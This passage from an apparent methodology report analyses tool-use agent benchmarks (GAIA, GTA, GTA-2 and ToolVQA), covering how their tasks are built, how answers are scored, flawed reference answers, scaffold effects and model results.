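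Missing pages already affect how agents work. Leni changed its plan on about 38% of the public questions, mostly because a source had failed. A GAIA score in 2026 therefore partly measures how well an agent finds replacements for lost pages, a useful skill that counted for less in 2023. Two agents with the same score in different years may have faced questions of different difficulty.

Reference answers can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them, and accuracy was considerably higher on the remaining 26. They used all 165 public GAIA questions, so any errors in those questions still affect their results. If five reference answers were wrong, a perfect agent would score 97%. The most accurate model missed about 34 questions, and it could have answered up to five of those correctly. It would probably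 have been confident in those answers, so its confidence ratings would look worse than they are.

Such errors matter more as scores rise. CustomGPT.ai's agent missed only 20 of the withheld questions, so nine wrong reference answers could explain almost half of its misses. An agent that had memorised the reference answers would get credit for the wrong ones too. A score of nearly 100% could therefore suggest that the answers had leaked.

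GAIA also has little room left to separate the best agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that tests meant to stay hard for years now reach their limit within months. GAIA lasted longer, but Hugging Face has closed the leaderboard for the public questions because it was "no longer informative". On the leaderboard for the withheld questions, an agent can move up several places by answering two or three more correctly.

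### What a high score is good evidence for

A score above 90% on the withheld questions is good evidence that a well-built system can find facts on the web, combine them and report a short answer about as often as an educated person. No system tested in 2023 came close to that score. The score is much weaker evidence about any single model in that system, since changing the scaffold alone can lower a model's score by more than 40 points.

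It is also a poor guide to how an assistant will do when it works unattended. Suppose a company wants the same 100 facts looked up every day for a week, from questions that employees type in a hurry. The most accurate model in Princeton's tests got between 59% and 74% of GAIA's questions right five times out of five, and it was less accurate when questions were carelessly worded. For that company, the model's average score of 79% would be too high an estimate, and the top leaderboard score of 93% would be much further off.

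GAIA's human-written questions and real websites avoid simulated tools and most hints about which tool to use, but leaked answers, repeated entries and scaffolds tuned to the test can still make its scores overstate ability. Few of the questions come with a photo, so a high score is little evidence that an assistant can work from the pictures that users take.

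## How GTA tests tool use on real images

Every task in GTA comes with one or two images, such as a photo of a menu, a screenshot of a map or a handwritten equation. Wang and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, released the benchmark in July 2024 with 229 tasks and 252 images. GAIA lets developers choose their own tools, but GTA supplies 14 deployed ones:

| Category | Tools |
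|---|---|
| Perception | Text recognition, image description, description of one region, object detection |
| Operation | Drawing a box on an image, adding text to an image, Google search |
| Logic | Calculator, plotting, recognition of written formulas, object counting, equation solver |
| Creativity | Image generation, changing an image's style |

Most tasks take two to four steps, and none takes more than eight. The reference solutions contain 557 tool calls, or about 2.4 per task, and 147 of the 229 tasks use exactly two different tools.

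### Fifteen examples and their variations

The researchers first wrote 15 example tasks. In one, a photo shows beers on a table, a second image shows the menu, and the user asks how much to pay. The agent has to count the beers, read the labels, find the price on the menu and work out the total.

Annotators then wrote variations on each example, with instructions to produce ten: six with the same tools in a new situation, two with one tool replaced, and two with more or fewer tools. One variation on the beer question asks how many boxes of eggs a cook needs for twelve servings of a dish, and comes with a photo of eggs and a recipe. This gives GTA a wide range of tool combinations, but many tasks share a pattern, so the benchmark contains fewer kinds of problem than a reader might expect from its size.

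Annotators also had to avoid wording that reveals which tool to use. The instructions rule out "please describe the image for me", which suggests the image description tool, and "Please detect the orange", which suggests the object detector. Each task had to take at least two steps.

Three annotators with a computer science background then solved the tasks by hand, running the deployed tools and recording each call, its arguments and its output. This gave every task a reference chain known to work. GPT-4 had drafted a chain for each task to show the annotators the format. If they kept parts of these drafts, the reference chains may resemble the chains GPT-4 tends to produce and raise its step-by-step scores a little.

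### Turning a table into a chart

In one of the 15 examples, the user supplies an image of a table and a sample chart, and asks for the table as a chart of the same type. The countries should go on the horizontal axis, with three colours for sales volume, revenue and profit. The reference solution has three steps:

1. The agent runs text recognition on the table. The tool returns the country names and figures as text, and the agent has to work out which figure belongs to which country and column.
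2. It runs image description on the sample to find out what type of chart the user wants.
3. It writes Python code that draws the chart and passes this code to the plotting tool.

The agent has to infer the first two steps and avoid confusing the two images, because the figures in the sample chart are irrelevant. Vague output from a tool can also spoil the result. If the image describer identifies the sample only as a bar chart with coloured bars, the agent lacks the information to choose between side-by-side and stacked bars.

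In step-by-step mode, the model might receive the request and the text recognition result, and it would then have to call the image describer on the right file. A plan that started with the sample chart would be equally good, but its first call would not match the reference chain.

### What the scores measure

GTA has five main scores. The first four come from step-by-step mode and the last from end-to-end mode.

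| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| InstAcc | The share of steps that the model carries out without an error |
| ToolAcc | How often the model chooses the right tool |
| ArgAcc | How often the model predicts the right arguments |
| SummAcc | How accurate the final answer is when the model sees all the correct earlier steps |
| AnsAcc | How accurate the final answer is when the agent does the whole task itself |

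The definition of ArgAcc is unclear. Wang and colleagues describe it as accuracy in predicting argument names, but it probably compares values too. A calculator call might have an argument named "expression" with the value "3 * 4". If ArgAcc checked only names, a model would get credit for writing "expression" even if it multiplied the wrong price. Copying names should be easy because the models receive descriptions of the tools, yet no model scored above 38%. Wang and colleagues also write that the difficulty concerns both the value and the format of an argument. If ArgAcc does compare values, it may reject harmless differences, such as a search for "vitamin C in oranges" instead of "orange vitamin C content".

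AnsAcc covers the 172 tasks with text answers. For 156 of these, each task has a whitelist and a blacklist, and an answer is correct if it contains every term on the whitelist and none on the blacklist. One example asks which two graphics cards meet certain limits on speed and power, and the answer is one 40HX and one 90HX. The whitelist would contain these two names, and a blacklist of the other cards would stop an agent from passing by listing everything in the table. But an agent would also fail if it gave the right answer and then explained why it had rejected another card.

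This method is less strict than GAIA's exact matching, because the agent can put its answer in a full sentence. It can still reject a correct answer if the wording is unexpected, such as when the agent spells out a number.

The other 16 text tasks have no single correct wording. One shows a warning sign and asks what the user should avoid and why. A program converts the agent's answer and three human answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The score, from 0 to 1, is how similar the agent's answer is to the closest human answer, so an answer can get partial credit for being on the right subject. An agent that averaged 0.5 on these tasks and failed all the others would have an AnsAcc of 4.7%, which is higher than the scores of four of the 16 models tested in 2024.

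#### Pictures that nobody grades

The remaining 57 tasks ask for an image. AnsAcc leaves them out, so the chart task doesn't count towards GTA's main score. A second version of AnsAcc includes image tasks, but it grades the arguments of the agent's tool calls and not the picture. For each image-making tool in the reference chain, it checks whether the agent used the tool and how similar its arguments were to the reference, then multiplies the results. If an agent had to restyle a photo and add a title, and its arguments for the two tools scored 0.8 and 0.9 for similarity, it would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the title covered someone's face, the agent would lose marks only to the extent that the title's coordinates differed from the reference.

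The published formula covers four tools: drawing a box, adding text, generating an image and changing its style. It doesn't explain how to grade a plotted chart. Some of the published scores that include tasks that produce images are also inconsistent with the number of tasks. Claude 3 Opus scored 23.44% without these tasks. Even if it had failed all 57 of them, its average over 229 tasks would be 17.6%, but the paper lists 14.47%. The scores that exclude these tasks are safer to use.

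### GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024

Wang and colleagues tested 16 models in the same scaffold, Lagent, which prompts the model to write a thought, a tool and the tool's input at each step. GPT-4 answered 46.59% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o answered 41.52%, and every other model answered fewer than 25%.

| Model | InstAcc | ToolAcc | ArgAcc | SummAcc | AnsAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.2% | 61.4% | 37.9% | 75.0% | 46.6% |
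| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 70.4% | 35.2% | 72.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.6% | 42.9% | 20.8% | 60.2% | 23.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.8% | 54.4% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 23.4% |
| Mistral Large | 59.0% | 38.4% | 11.1% | 68.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 48.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% | 68.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 47.6% | 36.8% | 4.3% | 69.1% | 8.3% |

Step-by-step scores can be very misleading. In the table, Llama 3 70B scored 69% on the final answer when it was given all the correct earlier steps, but 8% when it had to do the whole task itself. On a benchmark that tested only the last step, it would have looked almost as good as GPT-4.

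GPT-4o chose tools better than GPT-4 but gave fewer correct answers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to less accurate tool arguments. Of the four step-by-step scores, argument accuracy (ArgAcc) correlated most strongly with final-answer accuracy (AnsAcc) across the 16 models. Wang and colleagues say a model's weakest step limits its performance, since a mistake in the format, the tool, the arguments or the summary can ruin an answer.

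The figures give this explanation some support. Of the 557 calls, GPT-4o chose the right tool for 392 and GPT-4 for 342. But GPT-4o got the arguments right in 196 calls and GPT-4 in 211. Assuming the arguments can be right only when the tool is right, GPT-4 got the arguments right in 62% of the calls for which it chose the right tool, and GPT-4o in 50%.

Still, a difference of 15 calls is small, and drafting the reference chains may have helped GPT-4 on this score. GPT-4o was also slightly worse at summarising. The correlation is weak evidence of a cause, because strong models tend to be better at everything. The gap in correct answers, about nine questions, could be chance.

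### Failures of format

Many of the errors in 2024 had little to do with understanding an image or planning a task. Wang and colleagues sorted the faulty responses of two models by cause:

| Error | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the user for more information | 24 | 0 |
| Wrote only its thoughts, with no tool call or answer | 31 | 2 |
| Wrote arguments in invalid JSON, a strict notation for structured data | 5 | 118 |
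| Tried to call several tools in one step | 1 | 43 |
| Added extra text that made the arguments unreadable | 0 | 51 |
| Repeated parts of its instructions | 0 | 41 |
| Gave a final answer in the wrong format | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 62 | 260 |

In 55 of its 62 faulty responses, GPT-4 did nothing that the scaffold could act on. When it asked for more information, the request and images already contained enough, according to Wang and colleagues, so asking was a mistake. In ordinary use, the user could reply that the price is on the menu, for example, and the agent could carry on. GTA has no user to reply, so the agent cannot recover this way. GTA's score may therefore understate how useful GPT-4 was to someone who could answer its questions.

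Llama's attempts to call several tools at once failed because the scaffold accepts only one call per step. Many current scaffolds accept several, so the same responses could have worked there.

These failures would also have stopped a product built on the same scaffold, so GTA's scores were useful to anyone planning one. But the scores were a poor measure of what the models could do with a more tolerant scaffold. Weak models also had problems other than format. After extra training on the format, Llama 2 7B carried out 72% of steps without an error, up from 31%, but its AnsAcc rose only from 4.0% to 6.5%.

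### How realistic the tasks are

Annotators collected GTA's images by searching Google Images, taking photos and drawing diagrams. The images are real in the sense that no image generator made them for the test. Each image had to suit a question with a definite answer, and any text in it had to be in English. None of the images came from people's actual conversations with an assistant, in which they also send blurred, badly framed or irrelevant photos.

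The researchers then removed some of the difficulty that real images cause. They weren't trying to test the tools, so they discarded any task where a tool misread an image while the annotators were recording the chain, for example when text recognition made mistakes on a diagram. The tools handled every remaining task correctly at least once, when a person who knew the solution was running them.

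This rule makes the benchmark fairer, since an agent isn't marked down for tasks that its tools make impossible. It also makes the score a worse predictor of success with users' photos. Wang and colleagues don't report how many tasks they dropped. If a tool failed on one in ten of users' photos and the agent never recovered, GPT-4's score would fall from 47% to 42%. The drop would be smaller for an agent that notices an implausible result and tries another tool, but GTA does little to test that skill.

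Some noise remains. An agent can give a tool different arguments from the annotator's and get a worse result. About a quarter of GPT-4's failed tool calls fell into a category that consists mainly of internal tool errors.

#### Requests with a source attached

Many of the requests sound like things people would ask, such as which film someone can catch after work, what a warning sign or an internet joke means, or how long a bottle of fish oil will last a family of five. Others are clearly test questions, such as a variation that shows a dairy cow and asks how many gallons of milk it can produce at most in 725 days, according to the trade group Midwest Dairy.

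This request came from an example about oranges and vitamin C and needs the same tools: image description, search and a calculator. Wang and colleagues told annotators to specify a website, organisation or date in search questions so that a model could not answer from memory and the answers would not change. GAIA did the same for similar reasons. But an agent in GTA can also tell from a phrase like "according to BBC Good Food" that it needs the search tool. The rule against obvious references to a tool is therefore weaker for search than for other tools.

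GTA tests tool use in that its questions are very hard to answer without tools. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open models on 112 GTA questions with numerical answers. Without tools, the best model got 6% right.

#### Fourteen tools or only the right ones

If a model sees only the tools in the reference solution, rather than all 14, it doesn't have to work out which ones it needs. For the chart task, the list would contain text recognition, image description and plotting, which is the whole plan except for the order. In the 147 tasks that involve two tools, a blind guess at the next tool would be right half the time.

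The GTA paper doesn't specify whether the models received descriptions of all 14 tools or only those involved in each task. Each task's file contains only that task's tools, and the prompt just has a space for tool descriptions. In the 2024 results, the models could therefore have had a strong hint about which tools to use.

Zhang and colleagues used GTA's official software to compare giving the model all 14 tools with giving it a short list for each type of task. To make each list, they ran the model on a few other tasks of the same type and measured how much each tool's output supported the model's answers. Each list contained text recognition and either the calculator or the equation solver.

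| Model | All 14 tools | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.7% | 22.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.6% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 24.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2% | 45.5% |

With the short list, six of the seven models scored higher, and the average across all seven rose by 5.6 points. Six of the models did worse with a random short list than with all 14 tools, so having fewer tools did not help in itself. Each model was run only once, so any single difference, such as the six questions for Qwen3.5-9B, could be luck.

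The gain from GTA's own lists could be larger, because they contain every tool a task needs. Zhang and colleagues chose from only seven candidates, which did not include web search, even though some questions require looking something up. But the seven models are small and ran with extended reasoning switched off. Larger models may have little trouble with 14 descriptions, so the hint may help them less.

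Some companies connect an assistant to far more than 14 tools. In separate text tasks generated from templates, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of tools from 30 to 240. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell to 34.5% when it was given all of them, but stayed at 53.8% or above when it was given a list chosen for the task. A GTA score therefore probably overestimates how well a small model would do with hundreds of tools.

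### Scores since 2024

Small models have become much better at GTA. The best model with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored 10.6% in 2024. In September 2026, Qwen3.5-9B scored 40.2% with all 14 tools, close to GPT-4o's original result. The comparison is approximate because Zhang and colleagues used about two-thirds of the text questions and required an exact match.

Large models seem to have improved less, but the results depend heavily on the scaffold. Wizwand's *Multimodal tool-use on GTA*, a page that collects published results, lists these scores from March 2026:

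| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.2% |

GPT-4o scored 41.5% in the original tests and 57.1% here, a difference of almost 16 points. GPT-5 scored less than four points higher than GPT-4o here, a gap of between six and nine questions, depending on whether the test included the image tasks. The change of set-up therefore appears to matter much more than the change of model, although part of the difference in GPT-4o's scores may come from the use of a later version.

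The page also reports how often each model's code ran successfully, which the original GTA does not measure. *ReGRPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, uses the same three measures and runs GTA in a different scaffold called MAT-Agent. The March results probably come from a similar set-up, in which agents act by writing code. GPT-4o's code ran successfully 95.1% of the time, so the format errors that were common in 2024 may have largely disappeared.

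Scores from the two set-ups can also look comparable when they aren't. In *ReGRPO*, "ToolAcc" means the share of tool calls that are valid, but in the original paper it means choosing the right tool. A model that made valid calls to the wrong tools could score high on *ReGRPO*'s measure and low on the original.

Models could also have learned GTA's answers in training. GAIA withholds most of its answers, but GTA's tasks, tool chains and answers have all been public since July 2024. Scores of about 60% suggest that no model has memorised the whole set, but memorisation could still have added a few points.

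### GTA-2 and longer work

*GTA-2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) renamed the original benchmark GTA-Atomic and added a second set of tasks, GTA-Workflow. The new tasks require finished pieces of work in data analysis, teaching, planning, creative design, marketing strategy and research. The leading models scored below 50% on GTA-Atomic, and the best success rate on GTA-Workflow was 14.39%.

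The first result probably differs from GPT-5's 60.9% because of the scaffold. Wang and colleagues' default software still uses Lagent, while the higher scores appear to come from agents that write code. The researchers added GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and other models to their leaderboard in February 2026. These models date from 2025, so neither figure shows how the best assistants of late 2026 would do.

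Annotators wrote the original requests from scratch, whereas the researchers collected the workflow tasks from existing sources and rewrote them in a pipeline that involves people at only some stages.

#### Grading by checkpoint

Because a marketing plan can't be graded against a whitelist, GTA-2 splits each objective into smaller goals and keeps splitting them until each is specific enough to check. For example, a plan for a café's opening week might need a budget, a schedule and a poster. The budget could have three checkpoints: every item has a price, the prices add up to the stated total, and the total stays within the owner's limit.

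Checkpoints show which part of a long task went wrong, whereas GAIA's single answer does not. They also let the researchers grade a finished product regardless of how the assistant made it. But the score depends on what the checkpoints cover, so a dull poster with the right date and address could pass. An excellent plan could also lose marks for leaving out an item that the owner would not have missed.

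Agents can do much of the work on such tasks and still have a low success rate. Suppose each task has ten independent checkpoints, and an agent succeeds only if it meets all of them. An agent that meets each one 82% of the time would complete about 14% of the tasks. It might still be useful to someone who planned to finish the work by hand, but not to someone who wanted to send the result straight to a client.

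Partial credit can mislead in the other direction. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares scaffolds on 300 workflow tasks, found that a high partial score can hide unfinished work. A report with nine of ten required sections may still be useless if the missing one is the recommendation.

Agents did better when the researchers gave them feedback based on the checkpoints. In ordinary use, a user would have to read the draft and point out what is missing, so the improved score applies only to supervised work.

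#### The scaffold's share of the score

Wang and colleagues also found that agent frameworks such as Manus and OpenClaw completed substantially more of the workflows. These products can't always run inside the benchmark's own software, so GTA-2 can grade their finished output directly. This brings the comparison closer to what a customer would see, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because a product may also use a different model, more attempts or better tools.

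The default scaffold may be a poor fit for long tasks. An example configuration in Wang and colleagues' code repository stops an agent after ten turns and limits its input to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. The example is for an older, small model, and the leading models may have had more room. But with limits like these, even an agent that planned well could run out of turns or lose track of its instructions before it finished a report.

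*Harness-Bench* found that a scaffold's effect on both results and cost depends on the model. Agents sometimes used longer runs to improve their work and sometimes to reconstruct information they had already found. In one run, a Gemma model in the Claude Code scaffold detected that it had left out some notes, ran its program again and earned full credit.

The 14.39% is therefore best read as a strong model's success rate in a basic scaffold. A polished agent product would probably score higher, but how much higher depends on the model.

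## ToolVQA: machine-written questions about real photographs

GTA's 229 tasks are enough for a test but far too few to train a model on. Yin and colleagues at Peking University argue that larger collections tend to give away the steps, as ToolBench does, or use simple artificial inputs. MM-Traj, a set of about 20,000 generated tasks, relies on simplified PDF files, and no one had verified its long written answers. In August 2025, the group released ToolVQA (VQA stands for visual question answering), which pairs real images with implicit requests written by a model.

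### From photo to question

The pipeline starts with an image and no question. GPT-4o uses the information gathered so far to pick one of ten tools and write the tool's arguments. The tool runs, and GPT-4o uses the result to pick the next one. The ten tools, which include image description, text recognition and Google search, all have counterparts among GTA's 14.

Yin and colleagues call this a depth-first search on a graph of tools. Every tool is linked to every other, and the search follows one path to its end. They don't describe any backtracking, so the method amounts to choosing one step at a time. Each step builds on the real output of a deployed tool, which is an advantage over having a model write the whole plan at once.

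GPT-4o writes the question last, from the finished chain. Its instructions require the answer to be the result of the last tool call, shortened to a word or phrase if necessary. The question must also be useful in real life, and it must refer to the image as "this" or "the picture" instead of describing what it shows. Without that rule, the soda question might have named the brand, and an agent could have answered without looking at the photo.

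The pipeline writes the question last, so it already has the answer, but any mistake or oversimplification in the chain carries over into the question. One test item in *Supplementary Material for ToolVQA* (Yin, Lei and Liu, 2025) shows a plate with beignets and asks where the fried item originates. The only accepted answer is "Louisiana", which the search returned. An agent that answered "France", where the pastry came from before it reached Louisiana, would fail.

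### Matching examples to the steps so far

The pipeline also gives GPT-4o worked examples written by people. Reusing the same few would tend to produce the same few kinds of question, so the pipeline picks new examples at each step. It chooses those whose tool chains have the longest common subsequence with the chain so far. This is the longest list of tools that appears in both chains in the same order, even if other tools come in between.

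The supplement includes these four examples, whose tools can be worked out from the results shown:

| Example question | Tools in order |
|---|---|
| In which city is this café? | Description, text recognition, search |
| How thick is this ring? | Description, text recognition, calculator |
| How much food does this panda need per week? | Description, search, calculator |
| Where does the fruit on the top left mostly grow? | Description, object detection, region description, search |

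Suppose a new photo shows the front of a restaurant, and the pipeline has run image description and text recognition. The café and ring examples share two steps with this chain, while the panda and fruit examples share only one. GPT-4o would therefore get the café and ring examples first, and they suggest a search or a calculation as the next step. It would choose a search because the restaurant's sign gives a name but no numbers.

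The café example now matches three steps, and the other three examples match two each. The panda match can be worked out in a grid, with the restaurant's chain down the side and the panda's along the top. If the tools for a row and column are the same, the cell is 1 plus the number diagonally above and to the left. Otherwise, it is the larger of the number directly above and the number directly to the left. Numbers outside the grid count as 0.

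| | Description | Search | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Description** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Text recognition** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Search** | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the length of the match, 2. If GPT-4o is given the panda example next, it might add a calculation step and generate a question about how old the restaurant was in 2020. None of the four examples has that chain of description, text recognition, search and calculation, so the matching can combine parts of several examples.

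The published formula includes the tool's arguments in each step, but these differ from image to image, so the match presumably compares only tool names. The formula also doesn't adjust for length, so long examples aren't penalized for their extra steps. This may push the pipeline towards longer chains.

### Checking 23,655 questions

ToolVQA has 23,655 questions, averaging 2.78 tool calls each. About a third of them (7,849) ask for an image, such as a chart or a drawing, and the rest have short text answers.

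People rated samples from the full pipeline and from two simpler versions:

| Version | Correct answers | Necessary tool calls | Reasoning complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 90.8% | 87.5% | 2.38 |
| Same examples at every step | 41.6% | 54.3% | 1.61 |
| No examples | 27.3% | 21.0% | 1.10 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of examples can't suit different images. A poor example could lead GPT-4o to use the calculator on a photo with no useful numbers, and the instructions would then force it to give the result as its answer. The paper gives the sample size variously as 4,000, 1,000 and, in the appendix, 100. Even with a sample of 100, chance could not plausibly explain a fall from 91% to 42%.

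The 90.8% figure is for the pipeline's raw output. Most of that output, 21,105 questions, became the training set, which would contain about 1,900 wrong answers at that rate. For the test set, ten annotators filtered the questions and re-annotated 2,550 of the best. The test answers should be more reliable, although some, like the answer to the beignet question, are still debatable.

Some of the human-written examples are wrong too. The ring example subtracts an inner diameter of 6.69 inches from an outer diameter of 7.28 inches and gives the thickness as 0.59 inches. That difference includes both sides of the ring, so the correct thickness is half that, about 0.3 inches. GPT-4o might have copied this mistake whenever it used the example.

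In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) built a new dataset from 14,183 of ToolVQA's questions. The other 40% were not necessarily faulty. Many are probably missing because the new dataset leaves out the three tools that produce images. The researchers also removed questions when a model's newly written explanation of the evidence failed their checks, even if the original question was sound.

### Measuring reasoning complexity

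Yin and colleagues compare ToolVQA with other datasets on "reasoning complexity". They asked people to write out the steps they would take to solve each task as a tree, with each step branching into the next ones. The score is the average depth of these trees.

| Dataset | Reasoning complexity |
|---|---|
| GAIA | 2.61 |
| ToolVQA | 2.38 |
| GTA | 1.86 |
| m&m's | 1.63 |
| ToolBench | 1.43 |

A question's depth can be smaller than its number of tool calls, because some calls don't depend on one another. One of the human-written examples shows wine, grapes and cheese, and asks for the total cost at given prices. An agent could count the three items in any order and then add up the prices. This takes at least four calls, but a tree could put the three counts side by side and have a depth of only two. GTA averages 2.4 calls at a depth of 1.86, while ToolVQA averages 2.78 calls at a depth of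 2.38, which suggests that ToolVQA's steps depend on one another more often.

The measure gives reading a café's name on its sign the same weight as finding an old version of a Wikipedia article, so it doesn't show how hard the steps are. It also seems to leave out much of the work in GAIA, whose own annotators typically recorded five to ten steps for a Level 2 question. So the closeness of ToolVQA's score to GAIA's is not good evidence that its questions are nearly as difficult. The comparison also comes from ToolVQA's creators, rests on about 100 tasks per dataset and has no margins of error. ToolVQA's lead over ToolBench is more convincing because it is large.

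### GPT-4o with and without tools

Yin and colleagues graded whole tasks only on the 1,622 test questions with text answers, using GTA's method of required and forbidden terms. They tested GPT-4o in three conditions:

| Condition | Correct answers | Tool calls | Failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, no tools | 38.29% | None | None |
| Image and tools | 34.96% | 2,003 | 1,804 |
| Tools, no direct view of the image | 37.62% | 4,687 | 1,962 |

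GPT-4o did best without tools. It got about 54 fewer questions right when it could see the image and call tools, and about 11 fewer when it could learn about the image only through tools. The smaller difference could easily be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 30.3% without tools, 30.5% with the image and tools, and 24.5% with tools alone.

Yin and colleagues attribute this to the cluttered or wrong results that deployed tools return, which can do more harm than the tools do good. They had deliberately kept such results in the dataset.

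ToolVQA's figures suggest a different cause. When GPT-4o could see the image, 90% of its tool calls failed. Only 199 worked, so at least 88% of the questions had no successful call. On those questions, GPT-4o had no tool results to mislead it. It was mostly answering from the image, after wasting effort on failed calls.

Step-by-step mode provides further evidence, because no tools run in it. GPT-4o still carried out only 36.5% of steps without an error when it could see the image, and 73.0% when it could not. It chose the right tool 14.7% of the time with the image and 41.1% without it. Image description accounts for 31% of the calls in Yu and colleagues' version of the dataset, so always choosing that tool would probably have scored above 14.7%.

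Worked examples in the prompt also raised GPT-4o's score with the image and tools, from 34.96% with no examples to 38.63% with ten, slightly above its score without tools. The examples may have shown GPT-4o how to call the tools and what kind of answer to give, though the tools were still as noisy as before.

#### The cost of calling a tool

An experiment on text questions shows that the procedure of calling a tool can itself lower accuracy. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on school maths problems with distracting details added. The model solved 90.7% by ordinary reasoning and 86.8% when it had to write in a tool-calling format. It solved 48.8% with a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful and 76.6% with a working one. The working calculator therefore recovered 28 of the 42 points lost to the calling procedure.

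Some of that drop in score may come from the dummy's useless replies, which could confuse a model. The effect also depends on the task. On questions that required finding facts in a text, the same model scored 87.1% without tools and 86.4% with them. Still, the maths results show that access to even an accurate calculator can lower a score.

#### Newer models

Yu and colleagues tested newer models on ToolVQA's questions and let them see the images. Their scores for GPT-4o and Claude are identical to the 2025 scores, so they probably copied those scores.

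| Model | No tools | With tools | Tool calls | Share of calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 35.0% | 2,003 | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.3% | 30.5% | 585 | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.5% | 26.6% | 5,580 | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.4% | 54.4% | 1,569 | 28% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 22.7% | 37.1% | 8,491 | 18% |
| InternVL3.5-7B | 12.3% | 13.7% | 249 | 4% |

Gemini and MiMo, the two models that gained the most, made many calls, and most of them worked. InternVL's calls nearly always worked, but it made too few to gain much. Tool noise may still have lowered every model's score, but failed calls explain the pattern better. The 2025 results are therefore good evidence that GPT-4o struggled to operate these tools in this scaffold, but weak evidence that noisy tool output misled it.

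Training on ToolVQA's chains raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score with tools from 26.6% to 70.9%, well above Gemini's. Part of this gain came from better answers based on the same evidence. When Qwen received a complete chain and only had to state the answer, training raised its accuracy from 72% to 84%. The trained model had probably learned what kind of answer ToolVQA expects, as well as how to use the tools. (Yin and colleagues also trained a small model, LLaVA-7B, which reached about the same score as GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

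#### Questions that don't need tools

GPT-4o scored 38% without tools, so many of the questions are also a poor test of tool use. One shows a flip phone and asks for the first commercially successful model. An assistant that recognises the phone may be able to answer "Motorola's StarTAC" from its training data. Another asks whether a book came out after 1968, so a blind guess would be right half the time.

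The published totals don't show whether GPT-4o solved the same questions with and without tools. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, made this comparison on existing benchmarks for two other agents that write code to inspect images. Of the problems the agents solved with tools, 93% and 96% were also solvable without them. When asked what a glove was made of, one agent wrote code that only redisplayed the original image, while a model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

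Those percentages slightly overstate how well a single model does without tools, because a problem counted if either of two tool-free models solved it. ToolVQA's questions also involve more web searches, for which tools should matter more, and Gemini's gain of 27 points shows that tools can help a great deal. But a correct answer after a tool call does not prove that the agent needed the tool.

### How realistic ToolVQA is

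ToolVQA's images include photographs, product pictures and school exam charts, and Yin and colleagues removed those that were too simple. GPT-4o then wrote questions for the remaining images, whereas in ordinary use people take a photo because they already have a question about it.

GPT-4o's examples of what people ask come from ten university students and professors, two each from mathematics, computer science, economics, Chinese and art. Each wrote down 15 situations in which they often used tools at work, and Yin and colleagues merged these 150 scenarios into 34 examples. They say they studied "real user logs", but these seem to be the scenarios themselves, not records of actual conversations. A shop assistant or a retired person might ask about very different things.

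At least one ToolVQA example may not come from a user's work. It asks how much milk two cows can produce in ten days according to Midwest Dairy, and GTA has an almost identical task about one cow and 725 days. If the ToolVQA question was adapted from GTA, then GTA is a less independent test for models trained on ToolVQA.

#### The same opening move

Yin and colleagues made the first tool either image description or text recognition. To save money, they had GPT-4o choose the later steps from the text these tools returned rather than sending it the image at every step. An agent can therefore learn to begin nearly every task with one of these two tools, without considering what the user needs.

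This also limits what the questions can be about, because the instructions for writing them give GPT-4o only the record of tool results. If the description of the soda photo had mentioned the mural but not the can, GPT-4o could not have asked about the soda. The questions are therefore less likely to cover small or half-hidden details that image descriptions tend to miss, though such details are part of what makes real photos difficult.

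#### GPT-4o as author, tool and test subject

GPT-4o wrote the questions and also works inside the tools that describe an image, describe part of an image and count objects. These three tools account for 46% of the calls in Yu and colleagues' version. If GPT-4o miscounted the grapes in a photo, its mistake could become the official answer. An agent that used the same counting tool might repeat the mistake and pass, while one that counted correctly would fail. The annotators who checked the test set presumably caught many such errors, but the training set was not checked in the same way.

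A model may also have an advantage on questions it wrote itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found that models scored higher on machine translation tests they had created. Each model ranked itself first, partly because the models also graded the answers. ToolVQA avoids that source of bias because a program compares the answers with lists that people wrote. *Silencer* (2025) found that models also favoured themselves when they generated tests of mathematics and language understanding.

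No one has measured this effect on ToolVQA. Without tools, GPT-4o scored 11 points higher than the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. That gap is consistent with an advantage from having written the questions, but it could also come from differences in prompts or settings between the two studies. With tools, Gemini scored 19 points higher, so any such advantage was not enough to keep GPT-4o ahead. A fairer comparison would use questions written by several models and check whether each model does better on the questions it wrote.

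## Whether tool-use training carries over to unfamiliar tasks

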